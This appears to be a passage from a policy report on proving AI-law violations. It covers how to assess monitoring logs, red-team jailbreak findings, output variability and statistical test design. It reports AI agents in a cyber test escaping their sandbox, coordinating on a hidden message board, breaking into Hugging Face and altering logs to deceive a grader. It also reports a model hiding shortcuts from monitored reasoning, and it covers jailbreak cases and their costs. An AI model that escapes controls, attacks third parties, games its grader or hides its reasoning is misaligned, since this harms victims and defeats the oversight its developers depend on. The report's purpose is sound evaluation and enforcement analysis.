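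In 77.1% of the incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the continuing monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and they counted these incidents as non-compliant. But under data-protection law, they coded missing information as insufficient evidence, which accounts for the 92.2% of cases mentioned earlier. They classified only the other 17 of the 219 relevant incidents, nine as non-compliant and eight as compliant. Most of the gap between the two results may therefore come from this difference in coding.

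They warn that missing public documentation can mean either that a company failed to do something or that the company did it and nobody reported it. A journalist writing about a faulty hiring program, for example, has little reason to mention its maker's monitoring plan. They also say that their coding does not replace a legal judgment. The 77.1% cannot be a rate of law-breaking, because none of these incidents could have violated the monitoring requirement. The AI Act became law only in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

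The researchers' most striking comparison has a similar weakness. They rated 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring requirement, against 5.3% of the rest. But they judged whether a company was monitoring partly by how the incident was detected, so a large gap was almost inevitable. They caution that 24 cases is a small sample, and that companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways.

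An enforcer can still use missing evidence in one situation. If a law requires a company to keep monitoring records and the company can't produce them when the regulator asks, that is strong evidence that it broke the duty to keep them. A newspaper article that doesn't mention the records is not strong evidence that the company failed to keep them.

### What the Hugging Face records could prove

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has an unusually full public record because both the victim and the developer published accounts. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards switched off. The AI agents were not supposed to have direct internet access, but many reached the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages, then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face's systems. Mission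 Local reports that around 1,200 agents found an improvised message board on the server and 700 joined the attack.

The main dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published after its investigation.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package server; around this time an internal team notices disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
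| 5 July | A second alert; staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the server and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
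| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face could prove that somebody had attacked it but not who. It had more than 17,000 recorded events and used AI to reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that it did not know which model had powered the attacking agents. Comparing records with OpenAI's linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name and a third-party account that OpenAI's agents had used.

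Parts of the early accounts were wrong or incomplete. Hugging Face later corrected its post to make clear that the attackers had not hacked Modal, a cloud company. According to Fortune (2026), they had used an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers was running there. OpenAI (2026) first called the more capable of the two models involved "pre-release", but a week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. An enforcer who relied on either original account would have made a mistake that the defence could easily attack.

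Whether these records prove a violation depends on the duty the developer is accused of breaching. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth category and the deception category in the proposed FRONTIER Act both cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In both, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

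In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), Arnold and Llerena concluded that the fourth category arguably did not apply. They thought the test probably was not designed to bring out this behaviour, but the public record did not show whether the agents had hidden it. OpenAI's later report helps with that point because it describes models trying to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would not notice their cheating. However, OpenAI found little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers.

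The last condition, materially greater catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. More logs might not settle whether it was met, because that requires judging what the attack implies for future dangers. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California office that receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A court could disagree, but on the public record an enforcer would have a weak case that OpenAI broke the reporting duty.

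If the attack had been reportable, the alerts would have mattered a great deal, because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the server to communicate and reach other systems. But according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board when staff repaired the server in early July. An enforcer would have to establish what each group knew, whose knowledge counted as the company's, and whether the June events were already part of the same incident.

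The state could also try to prove that OpenAI failed to follow its published framework. The company had mostly monitored models' written reasoning when employees used coding agents, rather than during research runs like this test. That would be a breach only if the framework promised wider monitoring. OpenAI's first statement also did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but SB 53 penalises misleading statements only if they are material and concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

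A duty to monitor adequately would be easier to apply to these facts. OpenAI has concluded that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that an earlier warning was technically possible, but weaker evidence that the old monitoring was inadequate by the standards of the time, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what it had missed.

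The EU AI Act's requirement to mitigate systemic risk comes closer to such a duty. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available, although OpenAI was testing it with reduced safeguards. The other model did more of the damage but was never on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Act's duties did not apply to that model. Timing is also a problem. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the duties began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

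By contrast, if a law simply required developers to stop models under test from breaking into other people's computers, the published records would be nearly enough to prove a violation. The developer has admitted the break-in, and the victim's logs support the admission. Proof would not require knowing how many other tests ended without a break-in.

### Whether the records are trustworthy

A party that wants to use a record in a US federal court must first offer enough evidence that the record is what the party says it is. For computer-generated records, written certification from a qualified person can be enough. A company can make later tampering easier to detect by calculating a digital fingerprint of each log file and giving it to an outsider to keep. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and an edited file produces a different code. But a fingerprint can't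 reveal that the company left something out of the file before calculating it.

Selective records are harder to handle than forged ones. A developer could hand over genuine conversations from its best month, or from the country where its classifier works best. The regulator can reduce this risk by drawing the random sample itself and by asking for the total number of requests, the deletion schedule and the classifier's past thresholds. The regulator also needs to know which version of the model produced each answer. Even so, other companies may hold some of the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident are often spread among cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build on a model, so no single company can see them all.

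Using monitoring records as evidence conflicts with protecting users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a regulator who reads 50,000 conversations will read about some of these. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies obtain users' consent or remove identifying details, but they cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover the removed details. They also acknowledge that storing less data makes an incident harder to trace.

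A developer most concerned with privacy might keep only daily totals. For the invented chatbot, an enforcer would then see 10,899 flags but could not tell that about 900 were real. As a compromise, the developer could keep the full text of a random sample for a limited period under strict access rules. This protects most users and still lets a reviewer estimate the rate, though the sample will usually miss the conversation behind a complaint.

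Logs may also include a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This text is valuable to investigators because it may contain open admissions of cheating. OpenAI found that its models were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the grader. Such an admission is good evidence of why a model took an action that also appears in the logs. Reasoning that doesn't mention misconduct is much less informative, especially if the developer's training discouraged the model from mentioning it.

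Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The system that penalised shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) also had access to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty system, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

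The likelihood ratio shows that silence about shortcuts became weaker evidence of an honest solution during training. If honest solutions never mention a shortcut, silence at the start of training was about nine times (1/0.112) as likely from an honest solution as from a shortcut. By the end it was only about 2.7 times (1/0.364) as likely. An enforcer who counted mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving when it was getting worse.

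These figures come from one small run, and the effect may be larger or smaller in other models. But they give an enforcer good reason to ask how a developer trained its model before accepting clean reasoning as proof of good behaviour. They also make records of what the model did more important, provided that the model could not change them. OpenAI could check its models' reasoning against their actions because none of the tampering it observed had altered the logs that its monitors and graders used.

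## What red-team findings prove

A red team's full record of how it got a harmful answer is strong proof that the failure is possible, but poor evidence of how often it happens, because the testers chose the requests and kept going until something worked.

### One failure in many attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of producing a harmful answer, and no attempt affects another. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is then

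1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The invented chatbot complies with the law if its rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. Yet a red team that made 20,000 attempts would get at least one harmful answer with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or about 86%.

A model at four times the limit would almost always fail at least once. The likelihood ratio for a failure is only about 1.16 to 1, so knowing that one occurred barely helps a court tell the two models apart. A single failure proves a breach only if the rule forbids any failure.

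A rule that models must not be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, would be hard to enforce fairly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that all models are in principle vulnerable. If every model breaks the rule, officials can punish whichever developer they decide to test.

Real attempts are neither random nor independent, which can raise or lower the chance of finding a failure. Suppose the 20,000 attempts are 200 ideas, each tried in 100 slightly different wordings that succeed or fail together. The red team has then made only 200 independent attempts, and its chance of finding a failure in a model at the limit falls from 86% to about 2%. On the other hand, skilled testers learn from near misses, so their chance of success rises over time. Estimating a failure rate from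 a red team's success therefore requires knowing how the team searched.

Unsuccessful searches are also hard to interpret. CNAS reports that by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many requests. If those attempts had been a random sample, we could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below about 1 in 66,000 per attempt. But in February the UK's AISI developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. That was another company's model, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it suggests that a long run of failures with old methods is a poor guide to whether a new one will succeed.

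A jailbreak can also change the failure rate once other people learn it. Suppose the chatbot normally gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 20,000, half the permitted rate, and a red team finds a method that works on half of all attempts. If s is the share of requests that use the method, the overall rate is

(1 − s) × 0.00005 + s × 0.5,

which exceeds the limit once s passes about 1 in 10,000. Among the 10 million requests in the earlier example, about 1,000 uses would bring the model to the limit. The finding doesn't prove that anyone has used the method, but an enforcer who knows the method can search the logs for it. Together, the finding and the logs might prove a violation that neither could prove alone.

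### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes minor jailbreaks. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets these requests past the classifiers but not clearly dangerous ones.

If the European Commission accused a provider of inadequate safeguards, a universal jailbreak would be evidence about the whole system. The provider could answer a narrow jailbreak by fixing it and pointing to everything else its safeguards stopped. What a jailbreak produces also matters. A narrow jailbreak that produced working instructions for a nerve agent would be far more serious than a universal one that produced only textbook chemistry.

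Testers can also measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, and only $24 in Grok's weakest category. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

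A law could set such a minimum, for instance by requiring a model to withstand any attack that costs less than $1,000. One documented success within that budget would prove a breach, and nobody would have to estimate how often users receive harmful answers. A failed attack would prove much less. Days after the leaderboard appeared, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

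### What makes a finding usable

A court or regulator can rely on a red-team finding more safely if it meets these conditions:

- The testers recorded their method, including the settings and the failed attempts, so that the developer can check the result and the court can see how much effort it took.
- The record identifies the exact version of the model and its safeguards. Fable 5 passes some blocked requests to an older model, so a careless tester could blame it for an answer that the older model wrote.
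- Other people repeated the result. CNAS wants two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try variants of it.
- An expert judged how severe the output was, including whether it would work in practice.
- The testers established how broad the jailbreak is, by trying other requests, longer conversations and tasks that the model carries out by itself.
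- They compared the output with what other models and existing tools already provide.

Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic and its partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other three criteria. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

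This approach makes sense if the legal question is how much danger a model adds, as in SB 53's category of incidents that show "materially greater" catastrophic risk. It would not excuse a developer that broke a promise to block certain requests. It could also weaken standards across the industry, since each model that gives dangerous help lowers the rating of the next one that does.

A developer's own rating needs checking too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft scale but point out that developers usually grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to understate them.

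### The export controls on Fable 5

In June 2026 a disputed jailbreak led the US government to force two commercial Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, for cyber defence. Anthropic said that it, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, as saying that AISI had made "substantial progress" toward one. Within hours, AISI's testers had obtained malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps.

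The government reportedly acted on a different finding. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The White House then asked the NSA to help review the finding. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), the agency believed that someone could remove the model's guardrails.

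The next day, officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

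This was a national-security order, not a finding that Anthropic had violated a safety rule. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export law, apparently for the first time. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, and it threatened penalties for disobeying the order. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because the export laws it relied on were not written for AI systems that people use remotely.

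### What Anthropic saw and what officials said

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had given the company only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company said the technique had revealed a few known, minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

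Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had by then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among those that could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who also thought the finding was minor. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used software with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in, and needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. She considers this routine defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, which is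 good evidence of what defenders want from AI. But Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report, so their letter is weak evidence of what Amazon found.

Officials described the finding as much more serious, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. An official also complains in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that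 Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, while Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that, according to a US official, the government ran its own tests, but it doesn't give the results. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's position on what the Amazon researchers obtained, since weaker models could match it. It doesn't show whether the same method would have produced something worse if the researchers had pushed further. Fable 5's underlying model could do much more than those weaker models, so the fact that they matched its results on easy tasks is only limited reassurance.

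### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. By the official's account, CAISI and the NSA judged its early changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

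Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which partly supports Moussouris's warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That could be true even though officials had demanded further fixes, because strong safeguards can still fail to block a particular technique.

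DW reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so. Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and notify them of significant jailbreaks.

### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawal

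Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It said that every developer's safeguards have such gaps and that the same standard would therefore stop nearly all new releases. Its approach was to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. For this monitoring, it had required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days.

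The administration's concern depended on the model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could be more dangerous than a large gap in a weaker model's. Officials also could not be sure on 12 June that the gap was small. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a Politico interview in which a senior official called the export controls "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

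Weak evidence could justify a short restriction if missing a real danger would be much worse than a mistaken pause, as the formula for graded sanctions allows. That difference in harm is a less convincing reason for 18 days of controls, because in that time the government could have checked whether the method unlocked anything that weaker models could not do, and published a summary of its findings.

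The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the process regardless of which side was right about the jailbreak. It complains that no public standard defined a dangerous or safe model, that the government relied on verbal evidence without a report of any expert-led evaluation, and that companies had no warning of export controls. Anthropic had no regular way to appeal, so it had to negotiate privately. Cato calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than formal licensing, in which an agency has to give reasons that others can challenge.

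The NSA's reported review weakens the suggestion that no experts were involved, but outsiders could not check it. Cato and Anthropic both want Congress to create a process in law. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would at least come with a hearing on request, and a final order would come with a written finding.

### Protection for outside researchers

Amazon's chief executive could telephone the Treasury Secretary, but an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nobody to tell. Researchers may also take a legal risk by looking for one, because seeking harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Some companies offer security researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to act against people who test in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their standard security programmes.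 SB 53's whistleblower protections don't help outside researchers because they cover only employees.

A US court would not normally exclude a red-team finding just because a private researcher had broken a company's terms of use. But a researcher who fears a ban or a lawsuit may never make the finding or hand it over.

Confidentiality agreements can also keep findings from an enforcer. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must agree to keep their findings secret. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, such agreements can indefinitely prevent researchers from telling governments or other developers. An enforcer could probably still obtain a finding by subpoena if it knew the finding existed.

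After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected developers, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these submissions, and the channel covers only Fable 5. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

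Even if nobody answers it, an email like that can show when the developer received a warning, which matters wherever the developer's knowledge is legally relevant. It can't show how often the model fails.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to allow reports to governments and other affected developers. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. The CERT Coordination Center has handled ordinary software flaws in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's process. The clearinghouse could give an enforcer a dated, independently checked record, but developers can still decline to take part. A legislature that wanted this evidence could write the safe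 harbour into law, protecting researchers who report promptly, keep dangerous outputs confidential and stay out of other people's data.

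## How changing model behaviour affects proof

A test result, a log entry or a red-team finding records what a model did at one time and in one setup. An enforcer usually has to prove something broader, for example that the model exceeded a limit throughout March. The developer can answer that the model behaved differently on other days, or that it has changed since.

The same request can get different answers for four reasons. The model generates its words partly at random, the computers that run it introduce small variations, users phrase the request differently, and the developer sometimes changes the model or its safeguards without changing the name (version drift). A larger or better-chosen sample can deal with the first three, but a sample taken today can't show how the model behaved before the developer changed it.

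### Why the same request gets different answers

At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. The developer chooses the temperature, though some let business customers change it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random draw. Another model sorted the answers into refusals, partial help and full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got answers in more than one category. This still happened with 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely word, partly because the judging model was inconsistent.

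Because of this randomness, a single answer to a prompt is a small sample of what the model might do with it. The randomness doesn't make the model's overall rate of harmful answers unstable, just as a coin has the same chance of heads on every toss.

The serving system, meaning the computers and software that run the model, causes smaller variations. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server often processes several users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The resulting difference can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that running a model on four processors instead of two also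 generally made its results less reproducible. These conditions are controlled by whoever runs the servers, which may be the developer or a cloud company.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured the effect of batching on safety in three small models. Automatic scoring suggested that batching changed 0.51% of the safety results, but manual review of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17, lowering the estimate to about 0.16%. In a retest of 55 suspect cases, 22 of which had changed under the standard software, the effect was removed by software that makes each answer independent of the rest of the batch.

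A change in 0.16% of results is 16 per 10,000, but it would be wrong to add that to a model's rate of harmful answers and compare the total with the invented chatbot's limit of 1 in 10,000. The figure counts changes in both directions, and in a wider comparison of 15 models, batching turned help into refusal about twice as often as the reverse. Testers should still run the model with the settings the public gets.

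Users choose the wording, and the developer can only train the model to respond consistently. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 370 harmful requests as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question, then tried every version on five commercial models, all now old. For 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, the original wording got a safe answer but at least one rewording got an unsafe one. Repeating the original wording five times on two of the models produced no new unsafe answers, so chance doesn't explain the difference. No one type of rewording was the most dangerous for every model, so a test designer can't just use the worst type.

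Rewording the instructions given to a judging model can also move the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points, according to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026). If a regulator revised these instructions between two tests, an unchanged model could appear to have become much safer or much more dangerous.

### Changes under the same name

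The developer fully controls changes to its model and safeguards, but outsiders often can't tell when it has made one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months.

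Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a cheap way to watch for such changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services run by ten companies and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words in the reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models hosted by cloud companies and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no company confirmed a particular change.

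OpenAI also labels some responses with a code meant to identify the system configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names. Four of the names were dated versions, which researchers commonly treat as fixed, but each of the four returned between 37 and 163 different codes. Chauvin and colleagues had found OpenAI's models stable in an earlier period, so many of the codes may reflect routine server changes with little effect on behaviour. A new code is therefore weak evidence that the model has become more or less safe.

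### How many prompts a test needs

If p is a model's true rate of harmful answers and the answers are independent, its chance of passing the invented law's 5,000-prompt test is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound after a pass is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/5,000 = 0.0006.

So a perfect score gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 6 in 10,000, or six times the limit. Dividing three by the number of trials gives this approximate bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public safety benchmarks. The upper bound after a perfect score is about 1 in 174 for a set of 520 prompts and about 1 in 701 for 2,100 prompts, the largest set reviewed.

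The test can also be wrong in both directions, failing a model exactly at the limit 39% of the time and passing one at four times the limit 13.5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its model is within the limit, a developer would need about 30,000 prompts without a harmful answer. Even a model with half the permitted rate of harmful answers would fail that test about 78% of the time. A longer test that allows a few harmful answers separates models within the limit from models over it much better.

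| Prompts | Harmful answers allowed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at the limit | Chance of passing at four times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 78% | 61% | 13.5% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 22% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 105,000 | 5 | 57% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 314,000 | 22 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The three longer tests make the developer prove compliance, so a model exactly at the limit nearly always fails them. If the enforcer has to prove a violation instead, it would need at least three harmful answers in 5,000 prompts to meet the usual 5% significance level. A model at the limit would give at least two 9% of the time, but at least three only 1.4% of the time. One or two harmful answers would prove neither a violation nor compliance, and even a model at four times the limit would give three or more only about 32% of the time.

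A rule that names a test should therefore state the number of prompts, how many harmful answers are allowed, who benefits from an inconclusive result, and how retests count. If a developer may take the 5,000-prompt test five times and keep its best result, a model that gives harmful answers at four times the permitted rate will pass at least once about 52% of the time. If a regulator may repeat the test until the model fails, a model exactly at the permitted rate will fail at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time. The fairest solution is to fix the number of retests in advance and judge all the answers together, as one larger test.

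These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble real requests and that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. For rare harms, an evaluator with access to the model's word probabilities may have a better method than counting failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that steers the model towards harmful text and uses the results to calculate a minimum probability that a given prompt will produce harmful output. Sampling without steering usually gives a minimum of zero, which doesn't help an enforcer prove that a model is dangerous.

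### An audit repeated a year later

A larger test still describes only the version tested. Under New York City's law on hiring software, a bias audit is accepted for up to a year, which makes sense only if the software changes little in that time. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (November 2026), Facchini repeated one audit over 13 months to see whether the results lasted.

Facchini's audit had the models act as a venture capital fund. Each received a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, and the names signalled gender and origin. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

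The first round of the audit covered four models. By September 2026, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the cloud company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service the audit had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. In October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

The clearest bias in GPT-4.1 favoured founders from elite universities. In 2025 it offered them on average about €17,000 more than other founders, and a year later about €13,000 more. In standard deviations, the gap shrank by about a fifth, from 0.47 to 0.37. The prompts were identical, and a repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs seems unlikely to explain the change.

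The fall is statistically significant if every call counts as an independent observation, but not under the stricter approach of treating all calls for a founder's name as one group. A joint test of all nine biases that Facchini measured found a significant change even under the stricter approach. The evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed in some way is therefore stronger than the evidence that this one effect fell.

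The bias towards elite universities also appeared in every newer model, though not always in the same form. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Yet among the founders who got money, the gap in funding amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. A regulator who tested only those amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

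Facchini also read the companies' policies and contracts. The notice they promised before retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months but gave three for the models in the study. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and the promises appeared in documentation that the companies can edit.

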